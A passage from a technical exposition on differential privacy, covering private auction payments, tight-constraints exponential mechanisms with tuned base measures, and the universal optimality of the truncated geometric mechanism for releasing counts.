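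Let B(r) be the sum of everyone's reported values for r except i's. Let Z₋ᵢ be the normaliser that the mechanism would have without i's report, with the total mass of μ scaled to 1. Person i pays

(1/η)·ln Z₋ᵢ − (E[B(r)] − (1/η)·KL(M‖μ)),

where M is the output distribution when everyone reports, and r is drawn from it. The first term is the highest value of the others' welfare, less the penalty, that any distribution could achieve. The bracket is the value they actually get. The payment is the difference, which is never negative.

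If his true values are v_i, his expected value less his payment is

E[v_i(r) + B(r)] − (1/η)·KL(M‖μ) − (1/η)·ln Z₋ᵢ.

His report cannot change the last term. The other terms are the mechanism's objective, computed with his true values. When he reports v_i, the mechanism uses the distribution that maximises this objective, so no other report gives him a higher expected net gain, whatever the others report. His expected net gain from honesty is (1/η)·ln(Z/Z₋ᵢ), where Z is the normaliser with his report included. This gain is never negative because his values are never negative, so he does not expect to lose by taking part.

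Suppose two people want the same painting, one valuing it at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, and μ gives each an equal chance.

| ε | Chance that the higher bidder wins | His payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.050 |
| 10 | 88.1% | 0.383 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.500 |

As ε grows, the entropy penalty disappears and the mechanism becomes VCG, which for a single item is the second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. With strong privacy, the painting goes to either person almost at random, so the higher bidder's presence harms the other very little, and the higher bidder therefore pays very little.

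The payments remove any gain from lying, but a bidder who lies loses little. By the formula for the objective's shortfall, the loss is exactly the relative entropy between the two output distributions, divided by η. The bounded-range analysis limits that relative entropy to ε²/8, so the loss is at most ε/4, or 0.025 at ε = 0.1. A bidder with even a small outside reason to lie might still do so.

Huang and Kannan assume that people are risk-neutral, caring only about their expected value minus their expected payment. The assumption matters because the payment depends on the reports, not on which outcome the mechanism draws. At ε = 1, the higher bidder pays 0.05 even in the 45% of cases where he does not get the painting. A risk-averse person might refuse to take part, or misreport to reduce the risk. Huang and Kannan point out that no useful private mechanism can promise that nobody ever ends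 up worse off. Under such a promise, someone with no value for any outcome could never be charged, so privacy would rule out charging anyone else.

The payments, which each lie between 0 and 1, also reveal information about the reports, so they need noise too. Huang and Kannan add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε if each person sees only his own payment, and of scale n/ε if all n payments become public. The noise averages zero, so truthful reporting remains optimal for risk-neutral people. But at ε = 0.1, even the private version adds noise with a typical size of 10 to a payment of at most 1, so risk neutrality is a strong assumption.

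### How much welfare privacy costs

The general accuracy bound limits the welfare loss, so the loss grows at most with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Huang and Kannan's most favourable case is a choice of public projects. If a government picks 5 hospital sites out of 50, there are about 2.1 million possible choices. At ε = 0.1, the welfare loss is at most about 351 with probability 95%, regardless of the number of citizens. In a city of 100,000 people who each value the best choice at 0.5, that is about 0.7% of the maximum total welfare. Earlier work had shown that no private mechanism can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

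Auctions of many different items are much harder. If n people each want one of n items, there are n! possible allocations, and the bound on the loss is of order (n·ln n)/ε. Total welfare is at most n, so the guarantee is useful only if ε grows like ln n. Huang and Kannan prove that any private mechanism, even one that ignores incentives, needs ε to be at least of order ln n if its expected welfare is always to be within n/10 of the best.

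Suppose each person values one item at 1 and the rest at 0, and that item is equally likely to be any of the n. With the others' reports fixed, if person i's report did not depend on the item he wants, he would get that item with probability at most 1/n on average. Under ε-differential privacy, reporting the item he wants can raise this to at most exp(ε)/n, so the expected welfare of all n people is at most exp(ε). With 100 people and ε = 1, that is 2.7, while the best allocation satisfies about 63 of them on average. Privacy prevents each person's report from having much effect on what he receives, but a good allocation in this market has to depend on what each person reports wanting.

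The other setting is a procurement auction in which a government buys roads to connect k cities. Each possible road has a different owner, who reports the cost of building it, and the government needs a spanning tree, a set of roads that connects all the cities without loops. There are k^(k−2) such trees, so the exponential mechanism's extra cost is of order (k·ln k)/ε. Huang and Kannan show that any private mechanism whose expected cost is always within k/24 of the minimum must have an ε of at least order ln k. In both settings, the exponential mechanism therefore achieves the best possible trade-off up to a constant factor, and requiring honesty does not increase the order of the loss.

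Efficient algorithms can draw spanning trees with exactly the probabilities the exponential mechanism requires. But drawing an allocation of items exactly appears to be intractable, so Huang and Kannan use an approximate sampler. This weakens the privacy guarantee by a small δ and means that a participant might gain slightly by lying.

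## Base measures that depend on the privacy parameter

The auction mechanisms use η = ε/2, while Laplace noise and randomised response can use η = ε because their normalisers are constant. In other problems the normaliser varies under equal base weights, but the designer can sometimes keep it constant by choosing unequal weights that depend on ε.

### What the designer may use

The privacy proof requires the same base measure for every dataset, so μ may depend on anything fixed before the data arrive, including the list of outputs, a prior and ε. If the designer picked ε after looking at the data, μ would depend on the data through ε.

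A small breach of this rule can break the guarantee. Suppose a count can be 0, 1 or 2, the score is minus the distance from the true count, and η = 1/2, which should give ε = 1. If the designer doubles the base weight of whichever count is true, the mechanism returns 0 with probability 0.672 when the true count is 0 and 0.189 when it is 1. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3.56, so the actual ε is ln 3.56 ≈ 1.27.

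A mechanism can be designed using older data. Schmutte and Yoder note that the US Census Bureau designed the mechanism for its 2020 redistricting files using demonstration data based on an earlier census. The choice of mechanism may then reveal something the Bureau already knew about the population. This does not violate differential privacy, because the information does not come from the database being protected.

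### Equalising the normaliser

Suppose the mechanism's task is to report its input x, which may be the value of a statistic, such as a count, or the whole dataset. Two inputs are neighbours if some pair of neighbouring datasets produces them. These pairs of inputs form the edges of a graph, and d(x, y) is the length of the shortest path from x to y. The possible outputs are the same as the possible inputs, and output y has score −d(x, y). Replacing x with a neighbouring input changes each score by at most 1, so the sensitivity Δ is 1.

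Put the exponential factors for η = ε into a square matrix K with entries

K(x, y) = exp(−ε·d(x, y)).

The normaliser for input x is the sum of K(x, y)·μ(y) over all y, which is entry x of the vector Kμ. Every normaliser equals 1 if μ solves

Kμ = 1,

where the right-hand side is a vector of ones. This is one linear equation per input. If the solution has no negative entry, it is a valid base measure, and the mechanism is simply

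M(y | x) = μ(y)·exp(−ε·d(x, y)).

The distance changes by at most 1 between neighbouring inputs, so the probability changes by a factor of at most exp(ε). The mechanism is therefore ε-differentially private with η = ε, whereas the general theorem would guarantee only 2ε. Since d(y, y) = 0, the weight μ(y) is also the probability that the mechanism correctly returns y when the input is y.

*A differentially private mechanism of optimal utility for a region of priors* (ElSalamouny, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2013) calls this a tight-constraints mechanism. Privacy requires M(y | x) to be at least exp(−ε·d(x, y))·M(y | y), and here all these constraints hold with equality. The matrix K depends only on the graph and ε, so μ does not depend on a prior, unlike the base measure that suits a mutual-information penalty.

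### Three counts

For the counts 0, 1 and 2 at ε = 1, α = exp(−1) ≈ 0.368. With equal weights and η = 1, the normaliser is 1 + α + α² ≈ 1.503 at count 0 and 1 + 2α ≈ 1.736 at count 1, which has a neighbour on each side. The mechanism therefore returns 0 with probability 0.665 if the count is 0 and 0.212 if it is 1. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.14, which exceeds the privacy bound of ε = 1.

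The ends need more weight to make up for their missing neighbours. The equations are

μ(0) + α·μ(1) + α²·μ(2) = 1,
α·μ(0) + μ(1) + α·μ(2) = 1,
α²·μ(0) + α·μ(1) + μ(2) = 1.

Their solution is μ(0) = μ(2) = 1/(1 + α) ≈ 0.731 and μ(1) = (1 − α)/(1 + α) ≈ 0.462. Each end has 1/(1 − α) ≈ 1.58 times the weight of the middle. The mechanism's probabilities are:

| True count | Returns 0 | Returns 1 | Returns 2 |
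|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.170 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.170 | 0.731 |

Each step down a column multiplies or divides the probability by exactly e. If the three counts are equally likely, the mechanism's output is correct 64.1% of the time. Equal weights can also satisfy ε = 1 if the designer lowers η to 0.858, but the output is then correct only 59.6% of the time, and 48.8% with the textbook η = 1/2.

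For counts from 0 to n, the solution follows the same pattern: 1/(1 + α) at the two ends and (1 − α)/(1 + α) everywhere between. This is the truncated geometric mechanism. The geometric mechanism, as *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* defines it, adds a whole number z to the count with probability

((1 − α)/(1 + α))·α^|z|,

and truncation then moves negative results to 0 and results above n to n. If the true count is i, the total probability of a result at or below 0 is

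((1 − α)/(1 + α))·(α^i + α^(i+1) + …) = α^i/(1 + α).

That is the end weight times the exponential factor for a distance of i. The extra weight at 0 therefore accounts for all the noise that would have fallen below 0.

How much extra the ends need depends heavily on ε:

| ε | End weight ÷ middle weight | Chance of returning 0 when the count is 0 | Chance of returning 1 when the count is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
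| 0.1 | 10.5 | 0.525 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.881 | 0.762 |

At ε = 0.1 the noise is wide compared with the range, so it usually falls outside it, and the mechanism rarely returns 1 even when 1 is correct. Weights computed for one ε are not suitable for another. If the designer keeps the ratio of 1.58 and sets η = 0.1, the normaliser varies again and the guarantee is 0.121.

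### When a weight comes out negative

Suppose two reviewers each pick one of four proposals, and the organisers want to publish the proposal both reviewers picked, or "no agreement" if their picks differ. Changing one reviewer's pick can turn agreement on A into no agreement, but turning agreement on A into agreement on B takes two changes. The graph of these outcomes has "no agreement" at its centre and the four proposals as leaves.

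Solving Kμ = 1 gives each leaf a weight of 1/(1 + α) and the centre a weight of (1 − 3α)/(1 + α). At ε = 1 these are 0.731 and −0.076, and the construction fails because a probability cannot be negative. When the input is the centre, the four leaves alone contribute 4 × 0.368 × 0.731 ≈ 1.076 to the normaliser, so the centre would need a negative weight to bring the total to 1. The centre's weight is non-negative when ε is at least ln 3, about 1.10. With k leaves the threshold is ln(k − 1), so it rises with the number of proposals. With two leaves, which is the case of three counts, it is zero.

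In *Differential Privacy*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) suggest adding artificial links until the graph is regular enough. This is safe, because extra links only add privacy constraints, but it makes the output less accurate. Linking every pair of the five answers gives equal weights of 1/(1 + 4α), so the mechanism returns the correct answer 40.5% of the time at ε = 1.

If the five answers are equally likely, the best mechanism at ε = 1 is right 54.4% of the time and never returns "no agreement". It is still an exponential mechanism that uses the distance score, with zero base weight on the centre, equal base weights on the leaves and η ≈ 0.925. To see why this is the best possible, let s be the probability of returning "no agreement" when that is the truth. The four proposals then have a total probability of 1 − s. Each proposal can be at most e times as likely to be returned when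 it is the truth as when "no agreement" is. The five probabilities of being right therefore add up to at most s + e·(1 − s), which is largest at s = 0. Since the answers are equally likely, the overall probability of being right is at most e/5 ≈ 54.4%.

Geometers have studied the equation Kμ = 1 for their own purposes. They call a solution a weighting, and its total is the magnitude of the space, a measure of its effective number of points. Some of their results say when a designer can rely on the construction:

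- *The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) proves that the weights are positive for any finite set of points on a line and for any space of up to three points. With four points some can be negative, as happens with three leaves around a centre when ε is below ln 2.
- It also proves that they are positive whenever the points are far enough apart. For a graph of n inputs, any ε above ln(n − 1) is enough.
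- If symmetries can carry any point to any other, equal weights are a solution, as *On the asymptotic magnitude of subsets of Euclidean space* (2009) notes.
- *Continuity of the magnitude for finite metric spaces with nonnegative weightings* (2026) cites a proof that ultrametric spaces have non-negative weights. In these spaces distances come from a hierarchy, such as a classification of diseases in which distance depends on the level at which two categories meet.

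The solution need not be unique. ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example with eight answers, equivalent to two groups of four where each answer neighbours every answer in the other group and none in its own. At ε = ln 3, a weight of 3/8 on every answer solves the equations, and so does a weight of 3/4 on each answer in one group and zero on each answer in the other. Both mechanisms return the correct answer 37.5% of the time if the answers are equally likely.

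### Why no private mechanism names the input more often

Let π be the prior over inputs, and suppose a user's utility is 1 if the mechanism outputs the true input and 0 otherwise. For any ε-differentially private mechanism M, let z(y) = M(y | y) be the probability that M is correct when the input is y. The expected utility of M is the sum of π(y)·z(y) over all inputs y.

Applying the privacy constraint at each step along a shortest path from y to x gives M(y | x) ≥ exp(−ε·d(x, y))·z(y). Now add this up over all outputs y. The left side adds up to 1, and the right side is entry x of Kz. So every private mechanism satisfies Kz ≤ 1, and its utility is at most the value of the linear program

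maximise Σ π(y)·z(y), subject to Kz ≤ 1 and z ≥ 0.

This program has only one variable per input, because it leaves out most of the privacy constraints. Its value is therefore an upper bound that some problems may not attain.

Duality gives a way to compute the bound. Suppose some vector w with no negative entries satisfies Kw = π. Since K is symmetric,

Σ π(y)·z(y) = Σ (Kw)(y)·z(y) = Σ w(x)·(Kz)(x) ≤ Σ w(x).

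The last step uses w ≥ 0 and Kz ≤ 1. So no private mechanism has a utility above the total of w. For the mechanism built from μ, z = μ and Kμ = 1, so the last step holds with equality and the mechanism attains the bound, which makes it optimal. The bound also applies when a recipient guesses the input from some other privately published output, because post-processing keeps the guess private.

The proof requires non-negative solutions μ and w. The mechanism exists only if μ is non-negative. If K is invertible, the condition on w is K⁻¹π ≥ 0. When all n inputs are equally likely, w = μ/n is a non-negative solution, so the mechanism is optimal for the uniform prior whenever it exists.

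For three counts, multiplying out K⁻¹π ≥ 0 gives

π(0) ≥ α·π(1),
π(2) ≥ α·π(1),
(1 + α²)·π(1) ≥ α·(π(0) + π(2)).

For the mechanism to be optimal at ε = 1, each end must be at least 0.368 times as likely as the middle, and the middle must be at least 0.324 times as likely as the two ends together. A prior with 35% on the middle and 40% and 25% on the ends meets both conditions. With this prior, the mechanism returns the true value 63.7% of the time, and no 1-differentially private mechanism can do better.

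A prior of 90%, 5% and 5% fails the test, and the mechanism is right 71.8% of the time, while always answering 0 is right 90% of the time. But a prior can fail the test even when the mechanism is optimal for it. A prior of 42%, 16% and 42% breaks the third inequality, yet the mechanism's 68.8% accuracy is still the best possible, because *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* proves that the geometric mechanism with suitable post-processing is optimal for every prior on a count.

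### Regular priors and where they help

According to *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms*, a single mechanism that is optimal for every prior exists essentially only for a single count. ElSalamouny and colleagues therefore asked which priors a single mechanism can be optimal for with other statistics. They call a prior π regular if Kw = π has a non-negative solution w. Each row of K, scaled to sum to 1, is a regular prior that favours one input as strongly as any regular prior can. The regular priors are exactly the weighted averages of these scaled rows.

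When a tight-constraints mechanism exists, a private mechanism is optimal for all regular priors if and only if post-processing can turn it into a tight-constraints mechanism.

Under a regular prior, the probabilities of neighbouring inputs differ by a factor of at most exp(ε). This bound is necessary but not sufficient for a prior to be regular, as the prior of 42%, 16% and 42% shows. ElSalamouny and colleagues have in mind users with only rough prior knowledge, such as a medical researcher who expects between 1% and 2% of patients to have a disease but has no reason to think 15 cases in a thousand more likely than 16.

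The set of regular priors shrinks as privacy gets stronger. With three possible counts and ε = 1, the middle count can have any probability from 24.5% to 57.6%, provided the probabilities of the two end counts are suitable. At ε = 0.1, the range narrows to 33.2% to 35.6%, so hardly any prior is regular unless it is nearly uniform.

In *Generalized differential privacy* (2014), the same three authors replace the number of links with any distance, including kilometres on a map, and compare tight-constraints mechanisms with standard noise under a uniform prior. They tested these cases:

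| Published answer | Possible answers | Values of ε tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 150 people's values, each from 0 to 5 | 751 | 0.8 to 1.3 | Geometric noise |
| Two counts over 30 people | 961 | 0.9 to 1.3 | Geometric noise on each count |
| Location on a grid with 1 km spacing | 10,000 | 0.4 to 1.3 per km | Laplace noise in two dimensions |

In each case the tight-constraints mechanism named the true answer clearly more often, even when the recipient of the noisy answer guessed as well as possible. But for the sum and the pair of counts, the lowest ε in the table is also the lowest at which ElSalamouny and colleagues found that the mechanism exists, so a designer who wants ε = 0.1 would have to use a different mechanism. Where the mechanism exists, it is fairly easy to compute because it requires solving only one linear system. They contrast their 10,000 locations with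 an earlier method for location privacy that solved large linear programs and had been tested on 30 locations.

The measure of success also limits what we can conclude from these comparisons, because it counts a report one kilometre from the true location as no better than one 50 kilometres away. Another mechanism may be more useful for a user who wants to find nearby restaurants.

The choice of input also imposes a limit. Alvim and colleagues consider which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes, at ε = ln 2. Changing one vote can change the answer from any city to any other, so all six are neighbours and each has a weight of 2/7. The mechanism reports the right city 28.6% of the time. If the cities were instead numbered from 1 to 6 and the truncated geometric mechanism were used, the noise would have to hide jumps of five places, and the answer would be right only 22.4% of the time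 under a uniform prior.

But 28.6% is the optimum only for oblivious mechanisms, which here use only the winning city's name, not the votes. If the winner leads each of the other cities by 20 votes, the textbook exponential mechanism, with each city's votes as its score, picks the winner 99.5% of the time at the same ε. It does better because many votes would have to change before a city with a large lead lost, and a graph of city names leaves that information out.

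If the input is the whole dataset, the same theorem limits how well anyone can reconstruct it. Let each of n people have one of v possible values. By symmetry every dataset has the same weight,

μ = (1/(1 + (v − 1)·α))^n.

With five people, four values and ε = 1, this is 2.4%. If all 1,024 datasets are equally likely, someone guessing without any output is right 0.1% of the time, and no 1-differentially private output can raise that above 2.4%. ElSalamouny and colleagues also consider people whose values are independent, with probabilities 0.3, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.2. The limit at ε = 1 is again 2.4%, because equal weights give the same chance of success on every dataset, but the best blind guess is now right 0.24% of the time, so the output can help less. (They report that this prior is regular for ε as low as 0.48. Solving Kw = π for one person puts the threshold at ln 2, about 0.69.)

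### Average distance on symmetric graphs

Equal weights keep the normaliser constant whenever, for each distance, every input has the same number of other inputs at that distance. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) constructs optimal mechanisms for two families of highly symmetric graphs, again maximising the probability of outputting the true input. Aldà and Simon instead minimise the average distance between the true input and the output, which penalises close outputs less than distant ones.

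The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the graph is vertex-transitive, which means that for any two inputs, some relabelling of the graph carries one to the other and preserves all links. The graph must also have regular layers. When the inputs are sorted into layers by their distance from some input y, any two inputs in the same layer must have equally many neighbours in the next layer inwards, and equally many in the next layer outwards. On such a graph, the exponential mechanism with equal weights and η = ε has the smallest average distance of any ε-differentially private mechanism.

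The proof treats the mechanism as a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. The privacy constraints apply within each column, and the columns are connected only by the requirement that every row add up to 1. Aldà and Simon relax that requirement and ask only that the whole table add up to the number of inputs. They then improve the table in stages:

1. Scale each column to add up to 1, and find the one with the smallest average distance. Vertex-transitivity lets us copy this column to every other output, and the overall average distance does not rise.
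2. Within the column for y, replace each entry with the average over its layer. The average distance stays the same. The privacy constraints between layers survive too: average them over all the links between two adjacent layers, and regular layers ensure that each input in a layer counts equally often.
3. The column now has one value p_d for each distance d, with p_(d+1) ≥ α·p_d. So p_d/α^d never falls as d grows, which means that the probability lies at least as far out as it would if p_d were proportional to α^d. That choice is therefore the best.

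The result is a table with entries exp(−ε·d(x, y))/Z, where Z is the same for every column. Because d(x, y) = d(y, x), each row also sums to 1. The best table under the relaxed rules therefore satisfies the original ones, so no private mechanism can do better. Stage 3 shifts the whole distribution of distances towards zero, so the argument works for any loss that never decreases with distance, including squared distance.

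Strings of n bits, one per person, satisfy both conditions. Flipping the bits in which two strings differ carries one string to the other. A string that differs from y in d places has d neighbours nearer to y and n − d farther away. The normaliser is (1 + α)^n, so

M(y | x) = α^d(x, y)/(1 + α)^n.

This is a product with a factor of 1/(1 + α) for each bit that matches and α/(1 + α) for each that does not. The mechanism therefore reports each bit correctly with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)), independently of the others, which is randomised response. With a hundred people and ε = 1, an average of 26.9 bits are wrong, compared with 37.8 under the textbook calibration, η = 1/2.

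Randomised response is the best way to publish the whole string under this measure, but it is a poor way to publish a count, because the two problems have different graphs. At ε = 1, estimating the number of ones from the 100 randomised bits gives a standard error of about 9.6, while geometric noise added directly to the count has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Few practical problems are as symmetric as bit strings. Aldà and Simon also study a long path, such as the counts from 0 to a large n, which is not vertex-transitive because it has ends. They show that, as the path grows, the smallest achievable average distance under a uniform prior approaches 2α/(1 − α²), which is 0.85 at ε = 1. Equal weights with η = 1 give an average distance below 0.85, but the normaliser changes near the ends, so the true privacy guarantee is about ε = 1.21. Equal weights with η = 1/2 satisfy ε = 1, but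 their average distance approaches 1.92.

Changing the base measure at the two ends recovers the loss. The truncated geometric mechanism is 1-differentially private. It moves any out-of-range result to the nearest end, which never increases the distance from the true count, so its average distance is also below 0.85. Aldà and Simon conjecture that very large databases often come close to satisfying their two conditions, and that the exponential mechanism is then close to optimal, but they could not verify this for graphs of practical interest.

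## Counts: one mechanism that is best for every prior

The optimality results for symmetric graphs assume that all inputs are equally likely, and regular priors relax that assumption only partly. For a count, the designer needs no assumption about the prior. Arpita Ghosh, Tim Roughgarden and Mukund Sundararajan proved in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* that a single mechanism, which adds geometric noise, is optimal for every prior and nearly every measure of error.

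In this model, a user has a prior p(i) over the true count i, which lies between 0 and n, and a loss l(i, r) from relying on the answer r when the true count is i. The loss is never negative and, for each true count, never falls as the distance |i − r| grows. Absolute error, squared error, and a penalty of 1 for any wrong answer all qualify. An error of 3 may cause a larger loss when the true count is 5 than when it is 500, but for a given true count, answers that are 3 too high and 3 too low must cause the same loss.

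The theorem concerns oblivious mechanisms, whose output distribution depends on the dataset only through the count. An oblivious mechanism treats a ward where only Anna is ill exactly like a ward where only Boris is ill. A remap is a rule by which a user turns the published number into his own answer. With these terms, the theorem is:

For every n, every ε and every such user, the geometric mechanism followed by that user's best remap has the lowest expected loss of all oblivious ε-differentially private mechanisms that return a count from 0 to n.

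Only the remap depends on the user. The truncated geometric mechanism, which is an exponential mechanism with extra base weight at the ends, works as well as the untruncated version. All noisy results at or below 0 make low counts more likely by the same ratios, so merging them loses no information.

### What a user does with the output

To find his best remap, a user applies Bayes' rule to the published number and picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. Take the counts 0, 1 and 2 at ε = 1, and a user with the prior (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) who wants to name the true count. If he accepts the truncated geometric output at face value, he is right with probability

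0.1 × 0.731 + 0.8 × 0.462 + 0.1 × 0.731 ≈ 0.516.

If he updates his prior instead, he believes the following:

| Published number | Count is 0 | Count is 1 | Count is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.245 | 0.722 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.916 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.722 | 0.245 |

Whatever he sees, 1 remains the most likely count. He therefore always guesses 1 and is right with probability 0.8.

No 1-differentially private mechanism can do better for him. If z(i) is again the probability that a mechanism returns i when the true count is i, the earlier constraint Kz ≤ 1 gives z(1) + α·(z(0) + z(2)) ≤ 1. The probability of a correct answer is therefore at most

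0.8·z(1) + 0.1·(1 − z(1))/α ≈ 0.8·z(1) + 0.272·(1 − z(1)),

which is largest at z(1) = 1. At this ε, no published number could be informative enough to change his guess.

Remapping can also make a very noisy output useful. Suppose 99 people ate from the same pot, and the user knows that either all of them fell ill or none did, with equal probability. At ε = 0.1, untruncated geometric noise leaves the count of ill people unchanged only 5% of the time. But a user who reads any number from 50 upwards as 99 and anything lower as 0 is wrong only 0.35% of the time. Comparing the raw output with the truth, as many accuracy tests do, can therefore badly understate how useful a mechanism is.

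A remap that is best for each count separately can distort a collection of counts. If an agency publishes a thousand small counts and the user with the prior (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) remaps them all, he ends up with a thousand ones. The raw outputs are distorted too, since about 30% are 0, 40% are 1 and 30% are 2. *Preserving Target Distributions With Differentially Private Count Mechanisms* (2026) builds on the theorem and adds a constraint that preserves a chosen distribution of counts.

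### Why geometric noise is enough

Let x(i, r) be the probability that a mechanism returns r when the true count is i. The best mechanism for one user solves a linear program: minimise

Σ p(i)·x(i, r)·l(i, r), summed over all i and r,

subject to α·x(i, r) ≤ x(i+1, r) ≤ x(i, r)/α, with probabilities that are non-negative and add up to 1 for each true count. The prior and the loss appear only in the objective, so all users choose from the same set of mechanisms. This set is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a linear objective always has an optimum at one of its corners. The constraints that bind at a corner, meaning those that hold with equality, determine that corner completely.

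When the true count goes from i to i + 1, the probability of each output may fall by the full factor α, rise by the full factor 1/α, or change by less, in which case the output is slack. At the optimum, the probabilities of the low outputs fall by the full factor, those of the high outputs rise by the full factor, and at most one output between them is slack.

To see why, suppose that a and b are two outputs with a < b, that a does not fall fully and that b does not rise fully. If i is at or below the midpoint of a and b, move a small share of b's probability to a at every count up to i. All those counts are at least as close to a as to b, so the loss cannot rise. The move could violate only the constraints between i and i + 1, and those are not tight. If i is above the midpoint, move a small share from a to b at every count from i + 1 upwards. If every count is possible and the loss strictly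 grows with distance, the expected loss falls in both cases, so the original mechanism was not optimal. Ghosh and colleagues cover the remaining users with a limiting argument.

They illustrate the pattern with five people, α = 1/2 (ε ≈ 0.69) and a user who thinks the counts 0, 2, 4 and 5 equally likely and the others impossible. His loss is the distance to the power 1.5, and his best mechanism is:

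| Output | Count is 0 | Count is 1 | Count is 2 | Count is 3 | Count is 4 | Count is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/48 |
| Returns 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Returns 3 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Returns 4 | 1/48 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Returns 5 | 1/48 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

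Among the outputs in use, every entry is half or double the one to its left, except that the entry for output 2 stays at 1/2 between counts 1 and 2. The mechanism never returns 1. It does return 3, even though the user knows the count is not 3, because 3 is a good hedge between 2 and 4.

The one unused output comes with one slack step because the two numbers are equal at every corner. A corner needs at least as many binding constraints as there are unknown probabilities, and counting them shows that there cannot be more slack steps than unused outputs. There cannot be fewer either. If every output fell fully or rose fully over two successive steps without changing direction, the probabilities at counts i and i + 2 would add up to α + 1/α, which is greater than 2. They must add up to exactly 2, since the probabilities at each count add up to 1. So at each new step, either some output is slack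 or at least one more output switches from rising to falling. An unused output cannot provide a switch, so there are too few switches for every step, and a slack step is needed where one is missing.

Merging adjacent outputs of the truncated geometric mechanism produces this pattern. As the true count increases, the probability of output r rises by the full factor privacy allows at each step until the count reaches r, then falls by the full factor at each step. If the user reads both 1 and 2 as "2", the probability of the merged output rises this way up to count 1 and falls this way after count 2, but the privacy constraint is slack between 1 and 2. In the table, the merged output has probability 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 at count 0.

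Merging k adjacent outputs creates k − 1 slack steps and leaves k − 1 outputs unused. So for each output that the user's best mechanism uses, if it has s slack steps, we merge s + 1 outputs, and these group sizes add up to n + 1. The merged mechanism has the same binding constraints as the optimal corner, so the two are identical.

Among mechanisms with outputs from 0 to n, only the truncated geometric mechanism has this universal property, apart from versions that relabel its outputs. Laplace noise lacks it. If a count is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a user guesses it wrong with probability α/(1 + α) from the geometric output and √α/2 from the Laplace output. These probabilities are 26.9% and 30.3% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 they are 0.7% and 4.1%, a much wider relative gap.

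### Mechanisms that look beyond the count

Could a mechanism that uses the whole dataset beat the geometric one? The answer depends on what the user believes about individual people.

If a user has a prior over counts only, many priors over datasets are compatible with it. Ghosh and colleagues judge a mechanism by its expected loss under the worst of these priors, and show that an oblivious mechanism is always among the best. Averaging any private mechanism's output probabilities over all datasets with the same count gives an oblivious mechanism. Its expected loss is an average of the original mechanism's losses, so it is no higher than the original's worst-case loss. The new mechanism is also private, because all datasets with count i have the same number of neighbours with count i + 1.

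Schmutte and Yoder prove a similar result for users with a prior over whole datasets. If each record is a single bit and the prior does not change when people swap places, then for any private mechanism there is an oblivious one that gives the user the same information about the count. This covers the common assumption that records are independent draws from one distribution. The result does not carry over to sums. If a record can be 0, 1 or 2, for every prior and every ε there is some user for whom all oblivious mechanisms are suboptimal.

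The assumption that people are interchangeable matters even for counts. Suppose the data cover Anna, Boris and Clara, with α = 1/2. A user believes that Anna alone is ill with probability 1/4, Boris alone is ill with probability 1/4, and otherwise Boris and Clara are almost certainly the two who are ill. He wants to know whether the count is 1 or 2. An oblivious mechanism can be right at most two thirds of the time. But "Anna alone" is three changed records away from "Boris and Clara", so a mechanism that looks at the names can return 1 with probability 11/12 when only Anna is ill, and be right about 73% of the time overall.

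A second user has the same beliefs with Anna and Boris swapped. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no single private mechanism can be optimal for both users. Such a mechanism would have to produce some output with probability 7/12 on one dataset and 1/6 on a neighbouring one, a ratio of 3.5, but privacy allows a ratio of at most 2. The theorem therefore fails if users can have arbitrary priors over datasets and the comparison includes mechanisms that are not oblivious.

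### Users who guard against the worst case

Some users have no prior, or do not trust the one they have. Gupte and Sundararajan (2010), in *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents*, consider a user who knows only that the count lies in some set S. A drug company, for example, knows that at least as many people had flu as bought its flu drug. The user judges a mechanism by its largest expected loss over the counts in S:

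max over i in S of Σ x(i, r)·l(i, r), summed over all r.

The geometric mechanism is optimal for all these users too, again with a remap for each, but now the remap may have to be random. For the counts 0, 1 and 2 at ε = 1, a user who wants the highest guaranteed chance of naming the true count gets only 46.2% from the raw output, because that is its accuracy when the count is 1. No deterministic remap improves on this. If he changes each published 0 or 2 into a 1 with probability 0.212, his chance of being right is 57.6% whatever the count. That equals 1/(1 + 2α), and by the inequality z(1) + α·(z(0) + z(2)) ≤ 1, no private mechanism can guarantee more.

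Random remaps are not simple mergers of outputs, so the original proof does not cover them. Gupte and Sundararajan replace the matching of corners with a test. A private mechanism can be obtained from the geometric one by remapping if and only if, for each output and any three successive counts, its probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ satisfy

(1 + α²)·x₂ ≥ α·(x₁ + x₃).

The inequality comes from inverting the matrix K, as did the conditions for a prior to be regular. Some private mechanisms violate it. For example, at α = 1/2, an output with probabilities 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9 at three successive counts satisfies the privacy constraint, but 1.25 × 1/9 is less than 0.5 × 4/9. Such an output could help someone who wants to know whether a count is central or extreme, and the loss for that question does not depend on distance.

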